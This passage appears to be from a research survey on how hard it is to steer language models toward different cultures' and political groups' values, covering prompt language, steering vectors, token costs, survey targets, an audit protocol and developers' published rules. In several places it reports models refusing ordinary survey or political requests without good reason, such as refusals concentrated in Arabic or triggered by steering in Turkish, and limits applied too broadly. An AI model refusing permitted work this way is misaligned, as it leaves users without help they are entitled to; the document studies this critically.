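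The experiment shows that one-sided training can make opposing values harder to reach. It does not show that this happened to any commercial assistant, because developers train those on many goals at once. Some earlier results fit the explanation. For example, equal training produced smaller gains for Republicans, and inequality between Western and other countries appeared in Tulu 3 after its first round of post-training. Neither study tested whether one-sided training was the cause.

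A more direct test would follow one model through each stage of training and measure how closely it could be steered to match several countries' survey answers. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) ran a similar test on OLMo 3 7B, but for honesty instead of cultural values. The model's steering score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 during training as a chat assistant and rose from 4.2 to 6.4 during training for reasoning. These scores are very low, and the base model scored zero, so they are weak evidence about post-training in general. But they raise the possibility that the kind of post-training matters more than the amount.

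## Comparing steering cost across languages and regions

Most people write to a model in their own language and don't mention where they live. If the language alone shifted a model toward local opinion, speakers of every language would get some steering without extra effort. Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether it does. The question also affects measurement, because anyone comparing steering effort between regions has to choose a language for the prompts.

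### Whether the language of the prompt is enough

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The models assigned a percentage to each answer option rather than choosing one. The researchers then translated the whole prompt into the main language of each of ten countries. In more than 82% of 240 comparisons, the translated prompt brought the model closer to local opinion than the English prompt did.

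The table shows average distances from the survey answers in two of the countries (normalised Wasserstein distance, so lower is better).

| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.139 |
| Answer as a member of the country | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.123 |
| The same, with five real survey results | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.142 | 0.110 |

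In Liu and colleagues' averages, translation alone did about as well as naming the country in English, and for China it did worse than supplying survey results. It was mainly useful as an addition to other methods. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that matching the language works better than existing steering methods. For GPT-5, the newest model they tested, language was the weaker cue. Naming China in English reduced the model's distance from Chinese opinion from 0.165 to 0.105, while switching to Chinese reduced it only to 0.140. Switching to German brought GPT-5 no closer to German opinion.

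Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit from language alone. The gain ranged from −0.034 for Qwen3-235B to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all four models changed many of their answers.

The answer format probably explains part of the conflict. Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement, and a model that gives percentages puts agreement at 80% in English and 70% in the local language. Its distance from the population falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded single answers, which would miss this improvement because the model would say "agree" in both languages and its distance would stay at 0.40. But the format can't explain why Qwen's answers moved away from the survey.

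The two studies also differed in their languages and target populations. Wedgwood and colleagues compared answers to a Spanish prompt with those of everyone interviewed in Spanish, whichever country they lived in. Liu and colleagues used one country at a time and excluded countries where the survey used several languages. Their languages included Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, each associated fairly clearly with one country, but they did not include Arabic or Hindi. Their prompts also contained five examples of the answer format, in the same language as the question.

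Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. Recording a full distribution doesn't guarantee a gain, because Durmus and colleagues also did so in 2023 and found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. In both newer studies, prompts in the local language worked better on average when they also named the country.

Choosing a model built for the language is not an easy substitute. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais 2 for Arabic, YandexGPT 5 Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. Asking these models to predict local answers produced gains of −0.022, 0.010 and 0.031 respectively, far below GPT-5.4's gains in the same languages. At least two of them have only 8 billion parameters, so their size, rather than their regional training, may explain the low gains.

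### Steering vectors in several languages

Activation steering doesn't depend on the model understanding an instruction, but its results also vary with language. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (September 2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues used it to move four open models toward 12 "Chinese social values", including harmony, patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. The list matches the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas in Chinese around topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In each dilemma, one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it. The researchers had the dilemmas translated into five languages, and a student reviewer checked each translation.

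In one dilemma, a county governor must decide whether to build resorts that would help the economy but could damage wildlife habitats. The option for "freedom" stresses the local government's right to choose its own path of development. Mistral 7B rated from 0 to 4 how much this option resembled its own choice. It gave a 0 in Chinese, a 2 in English, a 3 in Japanese and a 4 in Russian.

The researchers used the same vector strength in every language. The table shows each model's average support for the 12 values before steering, with the gain in brackets.

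| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |

Mistral and Llama gained most in the language where they started lowest, so much of the inequality may reflect how much room they had to improve. The Russian figures for Llama need some caution because, if 100 is the maximum, the gain reported for a rival method would take Llama's score above it.

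A second measure, the probability of choosing the option that upholds the value, avoids the ceiling. Qwen3 8B started at about 62% in all four languages. The same vector strength raised this probability by 5.6 percentage points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 7.9 in Russian and 9.3 in Japanese. Steering toward Chinese values had the smallest effect in Chinese, even though the researchers had chosen the strength by testing this model on Chinese dilemmas.

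These gains don't show that the models moved closer to Chinese people's opinions, because the target is a list of principles and Xu and colleagues did not compare the models with survey answers from China. Many of the dilemmas also set a widely shared virtue against a vice, such as fairness against nepotism, which helps explain the high scores before steering. Vectors built from the Chinese dilemmas also raised scores in five other languages, which is encouraging for developers with little data.

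In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) built liberal and conservative steering vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from English texts and applied them in five languages. The vectors shifted the model's position on the Political Compass in all five, but in some languages they also had a less visible side effect, producing many refusals and irrelevant replies. The table shows how many of the test's 62 statements received no usable answer at one fixed steering strength, averaged over 11 wordings of the prompt.

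| Language | Before steering | Steered toward conservative | Steered toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |

A steering strength that did almost no harm in English made the model lose more than half its answers in Turkish, but only when steering in the liberal direction. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data in each language may be responsible. Slovenian doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model lost far fewer answers in Slovenian than in French, even though French is one of the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports and Slovenian is not.

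Researchers can make steering more even across languages by mapping them all onto a shared direction. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that separate vectors for each language reduced political bias unevenly, especially in Asian languages with little training data. Aligning all languages with English first made the reductions more consistent, though the paper acknowledges that this may carry over English-centred bias. The study also aimed for neutral answers in every language. If steering brings every language close to the same neutral point, the results are equal but less faithful to communities whose opinions lie far from it.

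### Longer and more expensive instructions

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. It turns sequences that were common in its own training text into single tokens and breaks rarer ones into smaller pieces, sometimes single bytes. Providers charge by the token, longer outputs take longer to generate, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. An instruction that needs more tokens in one language therefore costs more in that language and leaves less room for the conversation.

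Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measures this with a simple ratio, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages:

token premium = tokens for a text in a given language ÷ tokens for the same text in English

A premium of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens and so costs twice as much. But a low token count can be misleading. The tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaces up to half the text in some non-Latin scripts with an "unknown" marker, so the count stays low but the model never receives those words.

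In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found a median premium of 1.88 across 20 African languages with GPT-5's tokenizer. The premium was 7.4 for Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, and 8.9 for Bambara written in the N'Ko script. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap, but the average premium was still 2.38 with Gemma 4's tokenizer, the best one tested, compared with 3.31 with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

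Some of these figures probably overestimate price. Somide compares tokens per word, and languages differ in how many words they need. If an Amharic text uses 15 words where English uses 20, then 7.4 times as many tokens per word means only about 5.6 times as many tokens in total. The ratio Câmara uses avoids this problem.

Taken at face value, Somide's figures mean that a 200-token English description of a user's values would need about 376 tokens in the median African language and 1,480 in Amharic. Writing the description in English avoids most of the extra tokens, but the user must know English and may lose the benefit of a local-language prompt. Activation steering adds no tokens to the prompt, so the user doesn't face this increase.

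Token premiums also complicate the measurement of steering cost. Speakers of a language may need more lines of instruction to reach a target, and each line may take more tokens. Researchers should report both lines and tokens, because the extra lines come from how the model responds and the extra tokens per line come from how it splits text.

### Whether survey targets are comparable

Survey coverage limits which communities researchers can compare. The latest round of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and territories, and its organisers translate the questionnaire into any language spoken natively by at least 15% of a country's population. Assamese falls far below that threshold in India. Speakers of smaller languages may answer in a second language or not take part, which leaves no steering target for their own language. The language test by Liu and colleagues was narrower than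 the survey because it included only countries surveyed in a single language, which excluded all of Africa and South Asia.

Translation can create what look like differences in values. The World Values Survey reuses old translations for repeated questions, which helps comparisons over time but also preserves mistakes. Gurgurov and colleagues used official translations of the Political Compass but machine-translated the surrounding instructions. If a model answers differently in Turkish than in English, its politics may differ between the two languages, or the instruction may sound more forceful in Turkish. Testing two independent translations of the same prompt would give an estimate of how much wording matters.

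Even a perfectly translated question can measure different things in different places. Statisticians call a question "measurement invariant" when people with the same underlying attitude answer it the same way, whatever group they belong to. "Freedom" in the resort dilemma means a local government's freedom to develop land, which is not what many people elsewhere would have in mind. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) cite earlier research that found the value scales of the World Values Survey unsuitable for comparing countries outside wealthy democracies. They also warn that models may have memorised the survey's questions and published results, since it has run for decades.

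They used the European Social Survey instead, with 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models 47 questions in English, without steering, and measured how closely each respondent's answers matched the models' defaults. The match varied by country and by social group:

| Comparison | Difference in average match (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
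| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

In each row, the group named first was closer to the models. Differences in education, income, religion and similar factors did not explain the gaps between countries. Reweighting each country's respondents to have the same social mix barely shrank the gaps.

Country alone explained only 7% to 28% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, about as much as 15 social factors combined. For most models, country explained much less on 21 questions about basic personal values than on the full set, which included opinions on current issues. A ranking of countries by steering effort could therefore change if researchers swapped one reasonable questionnaire for another. A national target can also hide that the model serves educated, prosperous people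 better than others in the same country.

### How models give their answers

Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options to check whether their order mattered. In every model, the countries' new alignment scores correlated with the original scores at 0.966 or higher, so the ranking of countries was stable. However, a correlation can't detect a shift that affects all countries equally, and this test doesn't show whether some languages are more sensitive to option order than others.

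Models that answer cautiously, near the middle of a scale, can also appear to agree with people more than they do. On a five-point scale, a 3 is never more than two steps from any other answer, while a 5 can be four steps away. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to answer near the middle, and they had the two highest alignment scores. This effect may also distort comparisons between countries, since people in some places use the ends of a scale more readily than people in others.

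When models refuse to answer, researchers can end up comparing different sets of questions. Before any steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to an average of 29.3 of the 62 Political Compass statements in Russian and 27.0 in Spanish, compared with 0.5 in English. Qwen3 8B answered almost everything in all 14 languages. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini both refused mostly in Arabic. Wightman and colleagues made their ten models comparable by keeping only questions that all of them had answered. This removed eight questions, mostly on controversial subjects or particular institutions, and steering may matter most on those questions.

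Forcing models to answer removes the gaps, but the models may then report opinions that nobody expressed. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon and colleagues had three models label the views expressed in 300 Nepali YouTube comments about migration. Native speakers judged that 116 of the comments took no position on it, but the models labeled all 116 when the instructions required a label. Their macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 0.47 to 0.49. It rose to 0.67 to 0.75 when they could answer that a comment expressed no view. The same risk arises in surveys, where people can say "don't know" but a model often has to choose an option.

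### Human ceilings and local benchmarks

Even people who know a community well disagree about what its members think, so a model that falls short of a perfect score has not necessarily failed. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 pairs of opposing Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. GPT-4o read comments from each pair, with the communities' names hidden, and wrote questions and the answer each community would give. The tested models received 12 examples of a community's views before answering.

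The best models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time. This was about 35 points below a perfect score but only about 16 points below human experts, who chose the expected answer 81% of the time.

The human figure is uncertain. The annotators chose between two options, while the paper's example for models has at least three, so people may have had an easier task. A panel can also be more accurate than its members. Chen and colleagues report that the annotators' combined answers agreed with GPT-4o's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If the two answers were equally common, they would have agreed on about 91% of items.

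Each community needs its own ceiling, based on how well knowledgeable people score for that community. Suppose a model scores 65% for two communities, but knowledgeable people score 90% for one and 68% for the other. The model still has a lot to learn about the first community, but this test can detect almost no further improvement for the second.

*NepPlural* shows what a locally built benchmark adds. Its comments mix Nepali in its own script, Nepali in Latin letters and English, as people do online. Its categories include feeling trapped abroad and anger at the political system, which a general question about support for migration would miss. Native speakers also caught mistakes that the models agreed on. When one commenter asked how much a person could really save abroad, all three models labelled the comment as support for migration, even when they had the option not to label it. The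 native speakers read it as only a question.

Checking whether the models agreed with one another would not have exposed such mistakes. When forced to choose, the models agreed more than the native speakers did (0.72 compared with 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance). The benchmark is also limited because its three annotators were part of the research effort, and comments from three YouTube channels don't represent Nepali opinion as a whole.

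### An audit protocol

For any one model and steering method, the following steps deal with most of the problems above:

1. Choose the targets with local people. A panel that varies in region, age and religion selects the questions, rewrites any that don't fit and decides which internal disagreements the model must preserve. Two translators work independently on every prompt.
2. Estimate the noise and the human ceiling. Split each survey sample in half at random and measure the distance between the halves. Then ask members of the community to predict its answers.
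3. Set one tolerance for all communities before steering starts, and make it no stricter than the weakest human result.
4. Trace an effort curve for each community. Use instructions with matching content, several wordings and rotated options, and allow "don't know". Count both lines and tokens.
5. Report displacement, remaining distance, off-target effects and unusable answers separately for each group.
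6. Give the uncertainty. Resample respondents, questions and wordings, and calculate an interval for the difference between communities as well as for each result.

Suppose auditors apply this to speakers of two invented languages, Talvic and Orrish. The Orrish panel points out that its word for "family" covers a whole village, so the auditors rewrite four questions. They survey 1,000 Talvic speakers and 400 Orrish speakers. When they split each sample in half, the halves are 0.04 apart for Talvic and 0.07 apart for Orrish. Both halves contain sampling error, and each has only half as many people as the full sample, so the full sample's error is about half the distance between the halves, or 0.02 for Talvic and 0.035 for Orrish.

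Talvic speakers predict their community's answers to within 0.10 on average, and Orrish speakers to within 0.13. The auditors set the tolerance at 0.15. Each line of instruction takes 20 tokens in English, 30 in Talvic and 80 in Orrish.

| Lines | Talvic tokens | Distance from Talvic speakers | Orrish tokens | Distance from Orrish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.21 | 80 | 0.27 |
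| 4 | 120 | 0.13 | 320 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 480 | 0.12 | 1,280 | 0.14 |

The first prompt to meet the tolerance has 4 lines for Talvic and 16 for Orrish. The starting distances are almost equal, so they don't explain the difference. Steering toward Orrish speakers takes four times as many lines but almost 11 times as many tokens, because each Orrish line uses 2.7 times as many tokens as a Talvic one. When the auditors try the 16 Orrish lines in English, the prompt needs only 320 tokens but leaves the model at a distance of 0.19, which is outside the tolerance.

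The results for the 16-line prompts in the local languages reveal a further problem:

| | Talvic | Orrish |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Remaining distance | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Change on questions that should have stayed the same | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Questions without a usable answer | 2% | 18% |

The Orrish distance of 0.14 covers only the questions the model answered. Counting the other 18% at their average distance before steering, 0.32, raises the overall figure to 0.82 × 0.14 + 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.17, which is outside the tolerance. The Talvic figure stays at 0.12 under the same calculation.

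Resampling gives a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.17 for the Orrish distance of 0.14, so the apparent success was doubtful even before the auditors counted the missing answers. With four lines, the model is 0.08 further from Orrish speakers than from Talvic speakers (interval 0.04 to 0.12). The auditors can report with some confidence that the same four lines work less well for Orrish speakers, but they can't say the same about whether 16 lines are enough for them.

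## Values that developers make hard to reach on purpose

Some values are hard to reach because a developer wants them to be. A chatbot that refuses to write a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group is hard to steer toward that group's values, and few people would call this a fault. In an audit, however, a deliberate limit can look the same as missing knowledge or a side effect of training, so an auditor may mistake a safety rule for a fault or the reverse.

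### A test for intended resistance

Two questions help separate resistance that a developer intends from unintended resistance. Has the developer published a rule that covers the request? Does the model apply that rule in the same way to comparable requests from different cultures?

| | Applied alike | Applied unequally |
|---|---|---|
| **Published rule** | Probably intended | The limit is intended, but the inequality probably isn't |
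| **No published rule** | Either an unpublished policy or a side effect of training | Probably unintended, unless the developer has an unpublished policy |

Suppose auditors write 200 requests on behalf of people from culture A, such as a request for a speech defending a marriage custom, and 200 matching requests for culture B. The model refuses 8 of the first set and 24 of the second. Reviewers who can't see which culture is involved decide that the developer's published rule covers 6 refusals in each set. The other 2 refusals for A and 18 for B fall outside the rule, so it explains none of the gap between the cultures.

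OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that public rules help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It also says that the company's models sometimes break those rules because training can lag behind a new rule, teach something nobody intended or miss unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new setting. A refusal that looks like the result of a rule may therefore have another cause.

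The test can't detect a policy that a developer keeps secret. Bućan and colleagues cite evidence of censorship in Chinese models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and suggest that hard filters may limit how far some of these models can be steered. Such filters would be deliberate even if unpublished.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Neither developers nor users can override the highest-ranked ones, called "root" rules. The two root rules that matter most for cultural and political steering prohibit a model from producing hateful content about groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and from praising or aiding extremist agendas that promote violence.

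Most of the other rules are defaults that people can change. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. It should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Users can ask for one-sided arguments, and a developer can have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action.

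Under these rules, context alone can change a model's tone or style, but only an explicit instruction can change its neutral stance. "I am from India" is not an instruction, so it shouldn't make a model take a side on a moral question, and some of this cue's weakness may be intended. But when Wedgwood and colleagues used it with GPT-5.4, the model changed many answers while barely getting closer to local opinion. The rule could explain why some answers stayed the same, but it doesn't explain why others moved in the wrong direction.

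OpenAI applies similar limits when it adapts ChatGPT to a country. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company wants localised systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", but in ChatGPT, localisation may change only the language or tone, not the substance or balance of the facts. This limit would presumably prevent a government from having ChatGPT favour the national majority's view of euthanasia by default. OpenAI encourages developers who build their own products on its models to keep to the same limit, but does not require it.

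Local law is an exception. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit information, OpenAI promises to state in each affected answer what kind is missing and why. Users in two countries could get different answers to the same question under the same published rule. To check that OpenAI applied the rule consistently, an auditor would compare how it handled similar legal demands from different governments.

The limits on hateful and extremist content seem stable. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 that mainly concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to these limits or to the rule on one-sided arguments.

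None of these rules favours one country or political party over another. Nothing in them should make GPT-5.4 Nano harder to steer toward Ethiopian breakfasts than British ones, so that kind of inequality in OpenAI's models is almost certainly unintended. The rules do affect some communities more than others, because contempt for a protected group is more common in some places. A model can therefore refuse more requests from one country even if it applies the rules the same way everywhere.

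### Describing a view, arguing for it and acting on it

A limit that makes sense for one kind of request can be harmful for another. For example, a model can reasonably refuse to help an extremist movement recruit, but a historian may need it to describe the movement accurately. The examples in the Model Spec broadly follow this distinction.

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Describing** | Explaining what the terrorist group ISIS is; quoting extremist propaganda to show why it is harmful | Repeating the propaganda without that context |
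| **Arguing** | A case for Stalin as a leader, with his regime's killings acknowledged | A case for putting Christians in camps |
| **Acting** | An advert for a flatmate that excludes parents | An advert for a flatmate that excludes white people; a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS |

Description is the least restricted. OpenAI also lets its models translate, summarise or classify hateful text that a user supplies, because the user already has it. A researcher should therefore be able to use them to label hostile comments from a forum.

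The three ways of naming a country in a prompt roughly match these categories. Predicting how people in a country would answer a survey is description. Answering as one of them is closer to argument, although a fictional character can hold a view the writer doesn't endorse. Advising a user who mentions their country is closest to action, because the user may follow the advice.

Ziaei's fine-tuned model always answered "never" to the survey question about wife-beating. Whatever the cause, the result was the same as if a sensible limit on advice to husbands had also been applied to describing people's views, where it only makes the model less accurate.

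Anthropic draws a similar line in politics. According to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude models should be able to present the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that supporters would recognise. But Anthropic has also trained them not to produce rhetoric for propaganda or political adverts, or targeting strategies based on ideology. Argument is hard to separate from action here, because a persuasive essay that a student requests for a debate could also serve as campaign material, and the model has only the request to go on.

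An audit should report steering effort separately for description, argument and advice. A model that accurately predicts a community's opinions but won't promote some of them has a narrow limit that may well be deliberate. If it can't describe those opinions, the developer either set the limit too broadly or never chose it.

### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of whether their models treat political views fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from each side. One charged question asks why the military doesn't secure the border against an "invasion". GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

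- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing political questions without a valid reason.

The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare.

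OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often political responses are biased. If 1% of all responses were political, for example, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased.

This test measures how models behave by default, so a model could pass it and still write a poor conservative or progressive argument when a user asks for one. Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring steering because it compares how well a model handles matching requests from opposing sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Another model judges whether the two replies in each pair are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

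| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also refused the most requests, at 9%, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores don't show which side received the weaker replies, so Llama's 66% is not evidence that the model leans either way.

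The comparison isn't entirely equal because Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge, including of its own replies. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An audit for unequal steering needs to catch this failure, because such a reply leaves one side without the argument it requested.

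Both tests focus on American politics, although OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. A similar test for cultures would change only the community named in each request. Such a test is worth running because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused mostly in Arabic when Wedgwood and colleagues gave it the same survey questions in several languages. Anthropic's published aims for political discussion don't make Arabic a reason to refuse, so this resistance seems unintended.

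Both companies have continued this work. Anthropic includes political even-handedness in its safety report on a later model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader set of tests of whether OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, but notes that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules.

The US government has also put pressure on developers. An executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's even-handedness test in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic changed a model in response.

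An order about government purchases could indirectly limit what other people can ask a model to do, because a company that sells everyone the same model might change it to keep a government contract. Users could tell that the change was deliberate only if the company published the new rule.

### Cultural variety and human rights

Developers who want models to reflect many cultures may also have to decide what to do when a common opinion conflicts with human rights. Eren and colleagues summarise a study by Zhou and colleagues that used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters as standards. Models less aligned with Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations gave answers that varied more between cultures, but they were also more likely to produce output that conflicted with human-rights principles.

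A model that reports opinion accurately can't entirely avoid this trade-off. Suppose 95% of people in one country and 70% in another agree that a woman should be free to choose her husband. A model that always agrees with this principle shows no difference between the countries. A model that matches both populations disagrees with it 5% of the time for the first country and 30% for the second. The second model describes opinion better, but it would be dangerous if it gave advice in the same proportions.

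The finding also comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that steering any one model toward a non-Western culture makes it less respectful of human rights. The less Western models might have had less safety training.

A human-rights limit is a good candidate for intended resistance because its source is public, but the model should also apply it equally to every culture. In one example, the Model Spec recommends describing the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, by explaining why communities value it and mentioning criticism on human-rights grounds. A model that does this for jirgas should do the same for comparable Western institutions, such as church courts, so that it doesn't imply that only non-Western cultures can fall short on human rights.

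### Whether aligned models must lean left

If safe and honest models have to lean left, a developer can't remove the lean without giving up something more important. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes this case in roughly five steps:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means preventing hate speech, harassment, exclusion and unfair treatment, and these aims rest on principles closer to the political left.
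3. Honesty means following the best evidence, while denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
4. A model that is harmless and honest must therefore lean left.
5. Real neutrality would mean indifference to harm, so researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff supports the link between the left and harm reduction by citing research that associates left-led governments with lower inequality and less military spending, and liberal government in the United States with longer life expectancy. The article also cites a study in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left.

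The second step depends on which harms developers count. People who oppose abortion think it gravely harms the fetus, while people who support access to it point to the harm that bans do to women, so "avoid harm" doesn't settle the dispute. Hagendorff accepts that conservatives may also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' current guidelines leave these values out. But if the lean comes partly from these omissions, it results from choices that developers could make differently.

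The third step is more convincing for facts than for policies. An honest model should tell every user that human activity is warming the climate, but that fact doesn't determine whether it should prefer a carbon tax, more nuclear power or spending on flood defences. Many of the survey questions used to measure political leaning are about such policy choices.

The evidence about governments and voters can't fill the gap. Even if left-led governments do better on average by some measures of harm, a particular left-wing policy could still do more harm than its conservative alternative. The averages may also reflect other differences between places that elect left-led governments and places that don't.

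There are also empirical reasons to doubt that the lean is inevitable. Hagendorff attributes it mainly to post-training, but Ceron and colleagues found that the stances of most base models already match their training documents, so some of the lean may come from the text that developers happened to collect. In tests by Bućan and colleagues, Grok 4.3 started slightly to the right of centre on economic questions, although it was on the progressive side on social ones. Arguing that Grok is less aligned than other models would require evidence of dishonesty or harm, because citing its economic views would assume the conclusion.

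Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to a model's default position. A model can lean left when nobody specifies a viewpoint and still write a faithful conservative argument on request. To justify making a model resist steering, a developer would have to show that helping with the particular request is harmful or dishonest, which would be difficult for most disputes about taxes, immigration or family policy.

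Models accept most political personas. Bućan and colleagues tested personas that included hardline authoritarians and revolutionary leftists, and found a refusal rate of only 1.19% even when the prompt explicitly allowed models to refuse. They also cite research suggesting that refusals often come from a model's limited ability to represent a political position rather than from a safety rule. Refusals could be more common in other tasks, such as writing propaganda, which is harder to permit than choosing answers in a questionnaire. But deliberate limits can explain very little of the uneven steering in tests like this one, where the models almost always answered.

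## Is unequal steering cost unfair?

Some groups need more steering than others, or end up worse represented after the same amount. To conclude that this is unfair takes an argument with moral premises as well as factual ones:

1. People increasingly rely on language models for help in which values matter.
2. A model often serves a person's own values only after steering.
3. The cost of steering differs between cultures.
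4. The people who pay more did not choose to, and no good reason justifies the difference.
5. When an unchosen and unjustified burden falls unequally on the users of a widely used service, that is unfair.

If all five premises are true, unequal steering cost is unfair. The fourth premise can be true for one inequality and false for another, so the argument has to be judged separately for each inequality. For example, a rule against writing terrorist propaganda makes it harder to steer a model toward some values, but there is a good reason for the rule.

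### Who needs steering

The first premise is probably true. Arora and colleagues list writing, translation, tutoring, customer support and everyday decisions among the tasks people across the world now use models for. But much of this work involves no contested values. Someone fixing a spreadsheet formula loses nothing if the model's default values are far from those of their religion. The burden falls mainly on people who want advice about family, faith or politics, or who want stories, lessons and recommendations that suit where they live.

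It also matters whether people have alternatives. A reader who dislikes one newspaper can buy another, but switching AI models may not help much because different models' defaults are similar. All six models in DiSCo favoured British and American options, and all seven that Bućan and colleagues tested started on the progressive half of the society scale.

One objection to the second premise is that people may not want a model that mirrors their country. A woman whose family has arranged her marriage might consult a model because everyone around her gives the same advice. There is little evidence about what users want. When people in India, Japan and Brazil judged models trained on their countries' values, they chose the reply that was more typical of those values, which may not be the one they would prefer to receive. Nationality is also a poor guide to an individual's values. As Wu and Bodhwani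 point out, a model that matches a population's answers can still give an individual member an unsuitable answer.

The best reply is that the argument depends only on people having the option to steer. The woman in the example gets the outside view she wants by default, while her sister has to make an effort to steer the model toward advice that takes their parents' authority seriously. The objection does show that national averages are an incomplete target, so researchers should also measure how much effort it takes to reach values that users state themselves.

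### Distance or disadvantage

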